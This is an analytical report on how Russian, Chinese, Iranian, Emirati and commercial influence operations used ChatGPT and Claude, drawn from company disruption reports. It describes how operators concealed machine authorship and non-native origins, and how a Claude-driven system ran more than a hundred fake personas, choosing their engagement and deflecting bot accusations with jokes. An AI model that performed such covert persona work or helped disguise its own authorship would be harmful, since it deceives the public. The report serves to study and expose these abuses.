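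ChatGPT's part in the operation was small. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and asked mainly for social media posts advertising articles on the institute's site. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and logo, and others came from accounts that supposedly belonged to private individuals and posted little else. The users also generated replies to real writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, usually asking them to follow the institute. Most of the text was in English, and the users told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

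OpenAI's models did not write the articles. The company checked a sample of 36 that the site linked to named experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes all 34 as misattributed, but OpenAI says that only some carried the wrong author's name and that others were years old.

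One copied paper, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute in the United States. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her real photograph. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the name to Kate Hooper, one of the actual authors. OpenAI interprets the false attributions as an attempt to hide where the work came from, but because the two names are similar, this one could also have resulted from a careless search.

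The list of experts had the same problem. It included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, as well as two scholars who died before the institute was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whose genuine article the site offered for download, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she was not associated with the institute. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the list included at least three current and former experts from her own think-tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF, which the site names as a partner, denies that it is one.

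The site's own material consisted of a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably and country reports based on that index. OpenAI's models did not write these either. According to one report, France "was opened like a safe with historical capital". An article on Germany used the name "Svetofor coalition" for the alliance of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens, which Germans call the traffic-light coalition after the party colours. "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the author probably wrote in one of them and used a machine translator that left the word untranslated.

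One of the ChatGPT users also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels had posted. This suggests that the operator, or a superior, could not easily read the posts. According to Brandt, Meta used information from OpenAI to remove related activity from Facebook and Instagram. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.

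OpenAI could not determine how the users in Russia were connected with the institute. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but their role is also unclear. The institute denies that it is a front. It told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research, credits the writers whose work is in its library, and chose Tel Aviv as a natural setting for independent thought. It has also argued that other people's use of its name or index does not prove cooperation or funding. This is plausible, since anyone can promote a website without its owner's consent, but it does not explain the Howell page, which appeared on the institute's own site.

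### Comments and articles to order

Operators in three other Russian cases used the model for more of the original writing. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full version of its May 2024 report, describes a network it called "Bad Grammar". Its operators, the people from Russia who debugged their Telegram bot with ChatGPT, also used the model to write replies to particular posts, which at least a dozen accounts appear to have published.

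For comments in English, the operators told the chatbot to write as invented Americans from different demographic groups and both political camps, and sometimes two of these personas argued opposite sides under the same post. For comments in Russian, they mostly gave a theme and no persona, presumably because they needed less help to sound like Russian speakers. The network also generated what seem to have been private messages to another Telegram user who, judging by the texts, was a cryptocurrency scammer.

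The users behind the operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" were linked to a much larger outlet, the Rybar network, whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that they typically prompted in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others appeared word for word on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. In one case the main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

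The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, including networks of accounts and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious of these projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so they may show only what Rybar's people hoped to sell.

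"No Bell" was a single ChatGPT account, likely from Russia, that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta. Its user wrote long articles and social media posts about African politics, generally praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user openly said the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user prompted mainly in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's edits and detailed feedback in Russian.

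The posts went to Facebook pages that claimed to be news outlets in countries such as Ghana and Kenya. Many of the long articles appeared on real African news sites under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records or the university's library. His photograph matched one on an old networking profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The false academic career and stolen photograph gave editors a reason to print articles that ChatGPT could write.

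### Russian text in, French and German text out

Doppelganger, the long-running Russian operation that wrote comments in five languages, also used OpenAI's models to translate and edit articles. OpenAI found four clusters of accounts with different working habits, which suggests separate teams. One cluster translated what appear to be original Russian articles into English and French for a website long associated with the operation. Another generated, proofread and corrected French articles for a second site. A third turned text from one of the operation's German sites into short Facebook posts.

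The operation's text was fluent, but other parts of its work were careless. On the meme site 9GAG, someone put a comment about Ukraine above a video collage about Gaza. The operation also tried to restrict its articles to readers in the target country, but some German and Polish articles opened only for people in France.

"Stop News", which OpenAI first described in October 2024, combined propaganda with paid commercial work. Its operators, apparently staff of a Russian marketing company, used ChatGPT to write articles for websites that posed as British and African news outlets. They also asked it for advertising copy in Russian, including a welcome page for a St Petersburg renovation company with no apparent part in the campaign. Much of the English and French content was harmless news about sport or music, mixed with attacks on Ukraine and France. OpenAI noted that the operators relied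 heavily on cartoon-like images, probably to attract attention.

A year later the same operation had moved towards video. The operators pasted in a long Russian text, asked ChatGPT to turn it into a video script and translate the script into French, then asked for a description and hashtags to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they cut the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI traced some scripts to videos on YouTube and TikTok in which an artificial newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa.

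The German campaign "Helgoland Bite" presented its Telegram channel as independent local news. A website in the Pravda network, a group of sites tied to Moscow, regularly reposted the channel's posts word for word. OpenAI also found that the users asked for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including ways to contact them. The users had chat messages translated into German too, so they may have been trying to interact with people in Germany as well as write for them. OpenAI does not report that anyone replied.

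### Matching the text and tracing the operator

Investigators can show that an operation published a chatbot's text if they find the same words online. The Russian cases differ in how much of this evidence there is and in how closely investigators can tie the users to Russia.

| Case | Chatbot's main job | Published text found | Link to Russia | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | Writer and personnel office | Daily broadcasts, but no script paired with a recording | Operator tied to Politology | Anthropic |
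| Sputnik and RT copy | Sub-editor | Matching posts, similar headlines, at least one item on air | High confidence that state outlets used the copy | Anthropic |
| Burke Institute | Writer of promotional posts | Posts on five platforms | Users very likely in Russia | OpenAI |
| Bad Grammar | Writer | Telegram comments | Individuals from Russia | OpenAI |
| Doppelganger | Writer, translator and proofreader | Comments, posts and articles | People acting for a known Russian operation | OpenAI |
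| Stop News | Writer and translator | Articles, posts and video scripts | Activity originated in Russia | OpenAI |
| Helgoland Bite | Writer and translator | Posts on Telegram and X | Accounts apparently from Russia | OpenAI |
| Fish Food | Writer and translator | Exact matches on X and Telegram | Users linked to Rybar, some likely in Russia | OpenAI |
| No Bell | Writer | Articles and Facebook posts | Account likely from Russia | OpenAI |

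A match between chatbot output and an online post proves that the text was published, but not who published it. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from the ChatGPT user to the X and Telegram accounts, which sometimes posted other material. One team may have run all the accounts, or Rybar may have supplied text to accounts that other people controlled.

Prompts written in Russian don't prove that an operation is Russian, either. In "Trolling Stone", another case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, most users prompted in Russian and defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI placed the activity in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also in Argentina and Kazakhstan. It connected the Pakistani part to a contractor for hire and reported no link to the Russian state.

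In June 2024, a hoax about a Russian troll spread quickly on X, and people readily believed it. The post contained an error message that appeared to show the troll had run out of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI found that someone had written the message by hand, in invalid code that got the model's name wrong. The account behind the post had used ChatGPT for other posts, mostly telling it to be argumentative, and its owner was probably in the United States.

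### What the operators lacked

Stop News offers the strongest evidence that language was the skill these operations lacked. It published regularly in French but apparently had no French proofreader. The caption on one of its videos used "ces" where the grammar required "ses", an error that ChatGPT's translation did not contain. OpenAI infers that someone transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French checked it.

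When operators use a model as a translator, as Doppelganger and Stop News did, their own staff still write the argument in Russian. The chatbot then does the translation a bilingual colleague would otherwise do, and hides the fact that the author was not a native speaker. An operator who asks for comments in the voices of invented Americans relies on the model for more, including each character's manner and a new way to make the same point each time. In 2024 OpenAI reported a drop in language errors, but Bad Grammar was named for repeatedly posting ungrammatical English.

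Chatbots probably helped the newsroom users more by saving them time than by giving them skills they lacked. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had little need for a chatbot to write news in Russian, although the contractor who wrote for Latin America may have needed help with Spanish. The user behind No Bell could evidently work in English, and used the chatbot to produce long articles in a journalist's style.

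Sputnik and Rybar already had followings, and the Burke Institute used its experts' names without asking, so none of the operators got a reputation from the chatbot. Brandt argues that AI let the Burke operators avoid the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. This is truer of the promotional posts than of the operation as a whole, which still contained such mistakes. The institute's site mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", and "American Observer", a Telegram channel with a profile picture from ChatGPT, advertised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

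Some operators also had to hide signs that a chatbot had written their text. Bad Grammar posted several of the model's refusals as comments. No Bell's user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, which many readers now take as a sign of machine writing. In one of the user's articles published by a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes, which garbled the text.

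## What have Chinese, Iranian and Emirati operations used chatbots for?

Chinese, Iranian and Emirati operators, like Russian ones, have asked chatbots for posts in languages and voices other than their own. They have also asked for a lot of text they never intended to publish, including progress reports, manuals, target lists and campaign plans. These documents reveal more about how an operation works than the posts do, but they consist largely of the operators' claims about themselves, which companies can only partly check.

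### Chinese pictures, voices and newsreaders

The earliest Chinese cases involved image generators, not chatbots. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Digital threats from East Asia increase in breadth and effectiveness* described suspected Chinese accounts that had posted AI-generated pictures on Western social media since about March. One showed the Statue of Liberty with more than five fingers on the hand holding the torch. Despite such flaws, real users reposted these images more often than the visuals of earlier Chinese campaigns, which Microsoft described as awkward drawings and collages of stock photographs. Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023), posted the same day, suggested that the pictures most likely came from diffusion models, which build an image step by step from random noise.

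The material became more varied around Taiwan's January 2024 election. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* names Storm-1376, also known as Spamouflage or DRAGONBRIDGE, as the most prolific user of such material. The network posted memes that counted down the days until voters could remove the governing party, and videos with artificial newsreaders made with CapCut, an editing tool owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On election day it posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics maker Foxconn, seemed to endorse another candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and formally endorsed nobody. YouTube acted against the recordings before many people heard them.

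According to Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024), the company had never before seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. After the wildfires on Maui in August 2023, the same network also claimed in at least 31 languages that the American government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon", and illustrated the claim with generated pictures of burning roads and houses.

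Microsoft saw the finished clips and images but not the requests that produced them, so it had to infer that AI was involved. Extra fingers in an image were good evidence of AI in 2023. The reason it gives in Gou's case, that he never made the statement, is weaker because it proves that the recordings are fake but does not rule out a human impersonator.

Microsoft also had moderate confidence that the Chinese Communist Party ran a small set of accounts that posed as American voters and asked followers what they thought about immigration, drugs or a presidential candidate. In its full report, Microsoft said the operators might have been researching American opinion or might simply have wanted replies, but its blog summary presented the research as fact.

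By April 2024, Microsoft had found Russia, Iran and China all using generative AI to create content. According to Zhou's *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China* (2025), Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 and over ten times as many as in July 2023. The figures do not show China's share, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

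### Comments in other people's voices

The Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June 2025 used ChatGPT to stage conversations. In "Sneer Review", whose operators also had ChatGPT draft the operation's performance review, one account typically posted a comment and others replied, with ChatGPT writing both the comment and the replies. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. The operators posted a video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the operators generated for the video, and the TikTok version displayed 199, so most of the visible discussion was probably artificial.

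The same operators had ChatGPT write dozens of hostile comments about Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. They then asked for a long article claiming the game had faced a widespread backlash, and someone posted it on an online forum.

"Uncle Spam", another Chinese operation, argued both for and against American tariffs. Its operators created personas of military veterans who opposed the Trump administration, with generated logos as profile pictures. They also asked the chatbot for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for the best times to post. Meta had noticed in 2022 that this network posted during the Chinese working day, which is night in America, so OpenAI thinks they may have asked about timing in response to that exposure. OpenAI concluded that Uncle Spam originated in China and that Sneer Review likely did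 too, but it did not tie either operation to an institution.

Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that Microsoft's findings helped to expose, used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites that posed as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024). The operators also generated short comments in English and Spanish, sometimes by asking the model to reword other people's posts. One X account used the hashtag #DumpTrump and another used #DumpKamala. The accounts mixed political posts with posts about fashion and beauty, possibly to seem more like ordinary people. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports more than a dozen fake personas on X.

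The operators returned to ChatGPT within a year. This time they asked in Persian for about a dozen tweets at once and, as far as OpenAI could see, published them only on X. The accounts posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many had profile pictures of young women whose phones hid their faces, some apparently taken from Pinterest. The English tweets supported Scottish independence and Irish reunification, while the Spanish ones defended Latinos in America and claimed that Iran's military strength had forced the United States to negotiate. One account that usually wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about the bombing of tents in Gaza, perhaps because an operator had logged into the wrong account.

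OpenAI saw the Persian prompts and matched them to the tweets. It considers a link to Iran likely, but does not say in its published accounts which Iranian body, if any, gave the orders. Typical tweets from the second round had a few hundred views and no likes.

### Electricity bills and stolen data

The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also produced short comments in bulk. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators wanted Americans to blame data centres for their electricity bills. They asked for comments and comic strips based on a regional newspaper's coverage of a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available later. Fake accounts on X then posted the results with links to real news stories.

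OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it has a commercial stake in this subject. Its evidence shows that the accounts were deceptive, but not that worry about electricity prices is foreign or unfounded. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

The operation also addressed Chinese people abroad, using personas of Chinese immigrants in the United States such as students, mothers, clerks and investors. The operators asked the chatbot for messages to a YouTuber that would encourage a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI considered this a new tactic. Praise and questions from invented viewers might lead a real influencer to criticize American policy, and the influencer's audience would have no reason to doubt the criticism.

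Much of the operators' other use of ChatGPT was for office work. They asked it for code to log into accounts automatically, and had it strip links and sort usernames for their spreadsheets. They also had it polish work reports, one of which dealt only with Facebook. That report recommended giving each persona a believable daily life, building an audience with lifestyle content and paid advertisements, and keeping spare accounts in case Facebook closed some.

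OpenAI concluded from this material that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It doesn't name the company or any client. If the users worked for a contractor, that would explain why they wrote so carefully about keeping accounts active, since a client might well want to see that the accounts still worked.

The "Tech and Tariffs" operators covered more subjects and asked for text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Some of the Chinese comments repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish capital. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. The users' prompts included police terms, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked.

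OpenAI has weaker evidence about a related set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of their posts seem to have come from ChatGPT. OpenAI judges that these accounts probably belonged to the same network as "Tech and Tariffs", because the two sets interacted repeatedly and once quoted the same stranger's tweet within hours of each other. An account in the campaign also shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had appeared in an earlier Chinese operation called "Nine-emdash Line", but OpenAI considers this overlap too little to prove a connection.

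### Status reports on "cyber special operations"

OpenAI linked one ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked the model to polish status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians, which the reports called "cyber special operations". The user hardly used ChatGPT to write propaganda. OpenAI found posts online that matched the reports, but they did not appear to come from its models, and other people had carried out the campaigns with other software.

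In mid-October 2025 the user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The draft plan involved complaining to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of leaning to the far right, and posting about American tariffs to draw attention away from China. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

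That report listed hashtags that investigators could search for. One, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", had begun to appear in late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an artwork-sharing site. In November, a more idiomatic version of the phrase spread with the same memes. A YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own Japanese. None of the channel's videos had more than four views by the end of November. According to the user, platforms had closed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI assumes it saw only part of the activity.

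The status reports described a much larger effort, with more than 100 tactics, 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in other provinces. The operators supposedly worked on over 300 foreign platforms, with thousands of accounts. They also used AI for monitoring, translation and writing, mainly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. The user named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese, but OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had tried them.

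Some of the claims have good support:

- The user described a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same name appears in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024.
- The user described fake obituaries and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023.
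- The user described fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents. OpenAI found five that impersonated the activist Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024.

Other claims are harder to judge. The user wrote that operators had provoked Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account, but OpenAI could not tell whether the complaints were the reason. OpenAI also had no way to check claims that Chinese operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, or that they had forged documents from an American county court to try to get something removed from a platform.

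OpenAI concludes that Chinese law enforcement is carrying out a large and sustained strategy of this kind. Earlier findings support this conclusion. Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, and American prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of similar harassment that year. The evidence for the size of the effort is weaker, because nearly all the numbers come from one user's documents, and officials have reason to make their work look impressive to their superiors. One of the figures is unflattering, though, since fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

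Anthropic found a smaller example of Chinese planning in a surveillance case, where the operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria also used Claude to plan a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad. The plan involved networks of automated accounts and mass complaints to platforms. The operator also drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance systems to sell to Chinese government offices. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than a state security office.

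### Manuals for three Iranian institutions

The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned in 2026 wanted Claude to help them run entire programmes. Their three accounts were each tied to a different state institution. One belonged to someone working for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a part of the culture ministry with attachés abroad. Another served the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was linked to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, a branch of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

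All three tied their work to "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. To put it into practice, they used Claude to produce operating manuals, lists of code-named projects, sets of personas, early-warning protocols and schedules for amplifying posts. They also built databases of international officials and Iranian opposition figures to target.

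The user at the culture organisation prepared papers for the ministry under official branding. One set out an international influence programme in nine parts, and others contained plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The funeral plans are ordinary state administration, which suggests that this user relied on the model routinely. The influence programme was designed to be covert. In the user's words, the attachés were "not to be the narrator, but the director", so that foreign voices would seem to tell the story unprompted.

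The Mashhad command room ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, meaning "catapult". Dozens of activists rewrote public bulletins from Iran's security services in the voices of personas with no visible connection to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the material to more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of the armed forces.

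The official at Bina had Claude write messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesperson. During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, the operation also attributed false claims to the American research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Other material attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes.

Anthropic's evidence for the state connection is unusually direct. The users named their employers in conversation and produced documents with institutional footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of the Mashhad leaders and the Bina official. However, Anthropic does not describe any contact between the three accounts, and their shared doctrine is weak evidence that they were under the same command.

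It is also hard to tell how much of the planning was carried out. The users planned for 20 languages and worked in six, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish. Anthropic saw channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guard spreading the content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform. It also saw a Threads account attacking a news outlet. The Eitaa channels addressed Persian speakers inside Iran, so they are not evidence that the international programme reached readers abroad.

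### An Emirati campaign with a standing mission

In the Emirati case, a single operator used Claude to run a persona called "Deadshot" on the operator's own platform. The persona's setup contained a master doctrine file with one mission, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Brotherhood is an Islamist movement that the Emirati government opposes. Claude received the file in hundreds of sessions, so the operator did not have to explain the purpose each time, and work on very different tasks followed the same mission.

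Those tasks went well beyond social media. Anthropic found that the operator:

- built and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts;
- set up a front organisation with a stolen identity, which published human rights reports that the state had written;
- wrote testimony for two people to give at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council;
- compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists;
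- compiled files on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan.

The testimony depended on the audience not knowing its source. Delegates at the Human Rights Council may give particular weight to witnesses from a country at war, but they would discount a speech from a government with an interest in that war. The operator therefore made sure neither text mentioned the Emirates. An internal report similarly called the fake influencers' apparent independence the network's "greatest strategic asset".

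Anthropic contradicts itself on whether anyone gave the testimony. In its overview of trends, it mentions delivery in a live session of the council, but in its account of the case, it says it cannot confirm whether the testimony or the files reached their audiences. The account of the case deserves more trust because it addresses the question directly. Anthropic is also unclear about the stolen identity, referring to a real Swiss organisation in one passage and a real Sudanese one in another, so the operator may have copied one group or two.

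Anthropic has high confidence that the operation was linked to Emirati government officials, and describes it as directed by the United Arab Emirates. The published evidence is that the doctrine file named senior officials as the intended recipients and that the operator prepared several documents to deliver to them. This shows who the work was for but does not by itself prove that they ordered it, because a contractor hoping for business might also address papers to ministers. The operator paid for the social media network, but Anthropic does not say where the money came from. Anthropic may have evidence that it chose not to publish.

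Anthropic put both the Emirati and the Iranian cases in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, which seems high because that category requires breakout. Its public example from the Emirati network is a day in June 2026 when X accounts posted nearly identical graphics about Islamists in Sudan. The Iranian material spread through sympathetic or paid channels. Neither is evidence that independent users took up the message.

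### From posts to plans

The companies' accounts show operators increasingly using chatbots to help manage these operations. The reports from 2023 and 2024 mostly describe pictures, comments and articles. In 2025 the Sneer Review users had ChatGPT write up their own performance, and by 2026 the documents included status reports from a police campaign, manuals for Iranian propagandists and a doctrine file that governed hundreds of sessions. Anthropic lists this management use as a trend, alongside the use of memory files and custom software.

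Part of the change may reflect differences in reporting, since Microsoft's early reports covered only published material and the most elaborate examples of planning come from cases Anthropic selected. There were also exceptions, such as "Tech and Tariffs", which still consisted largely of short comments in 2026, and Storm-2035, which went in the opposite direction, from articles and comments on several platforms to small batches of tweets.

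The planning began before it showed up in chatbots. Chinese operators were already spreading the fake obituaries in August 2023, and somebody must have organised that campaign and probably reported on it. OpenAI later saw an official using ChatGPT to edit the reports.

A chatbot also makes it easy to write an impressive plan for a small operation. The Chinese users behind "VAGue Focus" claimed to use machine learning and automated data collection to identify influential people, and to run fake social media campaigns to help them recruit intelligence sources. When OpenAI looked for the operation online, it found nine X accounts and one website, whose English contact page still had a menu entry in Chinese.

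## What do firms that sell influence use chatbots for?

Firms that sell influence have used chatbots to write comments and articles, much as state propagandists have. They have also used them to run their businesses, asking for sales pitches, statistics to show clients, and software that manages fake accounts. Several of these firms also do ordinary advertising or technology work, so many of their requests look like those of any other office.

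In influence-as-a-service, the client stays hidden behind the firm. Anthropic points out that this lets the client plausibly deny involvement, and that the service suits people who can't or don't want to build such an operation themselves. The firm can reuse the same fake accounts and websites for multiple clients.

An AI company can read what an influence firm's employees type into its chatbot, but it cannot see the firm's contracts or payments unless somebody pastes them into the chat. In the five cases below, OpenAI and Anthropic name four of the firms and none of the clients.

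### Why "marketing" is often a true answer

Suppose an employee of an advertising agency asks a chatbot for forty short, cheerful comments and mentions that she works in marketing. Her statement is true whether a drinks company will publish the comments under its own name or the agency will post them under the names of forty invented voters on behalf of a politician.

This makes marketing hard to judge as a pretext. The employee's reason is true, and it misleads only if she leaves out that the public won't know who is speaking, which the chatbot usually can't check. The wording of the request may not help either. The Kenyan marketer, for example, used the same template for a cabinet minister and for shops.

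The techniques overlap as well. Advertisers divide the public into groups, write a version of the message for each, try to rank highly in search results and count the responses. They also use the word "persona" innocently, to mean an invented typical customer described in detail to help plan a campaign. A request for the biography of a 34-year-old mother in Toronto could therefore come from an honest agency or from someone planning to open a fake account in her name.

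A chatbot has more evidence of what a firm is doing when it sees the whole project. An agency has no honest reason to have a fake account post normally for a while before using it, or to sign news reports with the names of invented journalists. In several of the cases below, operators asked for this kind of help, so the description of the firm as a marketing company was true but explained only part of the work.

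### STOIC's reusable accounts

STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns, used a group of OpenAI accounts to write and edit material for X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and several websites. OpenAI banned the accounts in May 2024. It called the operation "Zero Zeno", with "Zeno" taken from the founder of Stoic philosophy and "Zero" referring to the small response the posts received.

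The operators had the model invent people based on age, gender and location, and write biographies for their social media accounts. The model also wrote web articles and comments. Some articles and posts appeared on four websites that posed as activist groups concerned with the war in Gaza or with relations between Jews and Muslims. When the operation posted on Instagram or X, its other accounts often replied with comments the model had written.

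The operators chose pictures carelessly. Many accounts used faces apparently made by an older kind of image generator. Such faces are free to download in large numbers, yet the operators gave the same one to several accounts, and sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post. The model had written a different biography for each persona, but the repeated faces made it obvious that something was wrong.

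The campaigns' posts in English criticised UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and warned Canadians about "radical Islamists". Others accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, or presented Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. Posts in Hebrew praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, and its leaders. In May 2024 the network also began to criticise India's ruling party, the BJP, and praise the opposition Congress party, but OpenAI stopped some of this activity within 24 hours. The firm seems to have been preparing another campaign for Ghana.

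Accounts moved between these subjects. In the first four days of May, one X account published a post probably meant to establish its persona, then a comment about Canada, then one about India. This is the clearest sign in OpenAI's description that the operation was commercial. A group that cared about Canadian politics would have little reason to make accounts posing as Canadians comment on India, but a firm with a new job might well use whatever accounts it had.

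OpenAI names no client, and the subjects do not show who paid, though they suggest there may have been more than one client. The Congress party, for example, stood to gain from praise during an election, but OpenAI reports no evidence that the party ordered it or knew about it. Its supporters, rivals of the BJP abroad or the firm's own salespeople could also have had reasons to start such a campaign.

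The operators also asked the model to research people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, but it refused to give them personal information. Losing access to the model did not put STOIC out of business, and OpenAI wrote in its shorter announcement that it had disrupted "the activity, not the company". The operation had already acquired new accounts after the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American research group, exposed some of the network and platforms disabled those accounts.

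### Comments for a president, and pitches for the next client

The Philippine marketing company Comm&Sense Inc used ChatGPT to run a covert campaign and to sell it. OpenAI found that the users had the model write comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most praised President Ferdinand Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Some used the nickname "Princess Fiona" for Duterte, probably after the character in the *Shrek* films.

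In about mid-February 2025, five of the operation's own TikTok channels began posting the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts then posted the comments from ChatGPT under those videos. These accounts had posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers or fewer. OpenAI thinks they may have been used to make the channels look more popular than they were.

On Facebook, the comments appeared under reports by mainstream news outlets with no apparent connection to the campaign. The accounts usually had no friends and had probably existed only since mid-December 2024.

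ChatGPT wrote sales pitches for the company that described the five TikTok channels and their aim of promoting the president's agenda. The users also asked for statistical analyses of the operation. OpenAI believes that they wanted this material for a current client and possible future ones. The company was therefore marketing a campaign that looked to Filipinos like spontaneous support for Marcos.

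OpenAI infers from the pitches that a client existed, but does not name the client. It reports no evidence that Marcos or his office paid for the comments. There is much stronger evidence for the company's name and its ordinary marketing work than for who paid. After the ban, the same operator appears to have tried several times to return to ChatGPT.

### A hundred personas and a decision for each post

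STOIC and Comm&Sense used a chatbot mainly to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a service with clients in several countries that also had the model decide what its fake accounts should do. The service ran more than a hundred accounts on X and Facebook, each with a political persona.

According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site that quotes Anthropic's full report, the operator kept a record of each persona in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can find and change it. Each record covered the persona's attributes, its past online activity and the political themes it was meant to promote.

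With such records in the prompt, a language model can give a persona the same opinions and manner on both X and Facebook. The model does not automatically retain what one of a hundred personas said last week, and a persona that contradicts itself may attract suspicion. The operator could also use the records to track and update many personas at once, for example when a theme changed.

Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. If it chose to comment, it wrote the comment in the persona's voice and in a suitable language. It also wrote prompts for two image generators and judged the resulting pictures.

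The option to ignore a post helps an account seem human, since real people pass over most of what they see and an account that answers everything within its subject looks automated. In an older operation, an employee would have to read each account's feed and decide which posts to answer. Here the model was used for this work as well as the writing, though Anthropic calls the system semi-autonomous and doesn't specify how much people supervised it.

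The operator also gave instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm when other users said that an account was a bot. A joke is a sensible response because it sounds human and avoids a factual denial that someone might disprove.

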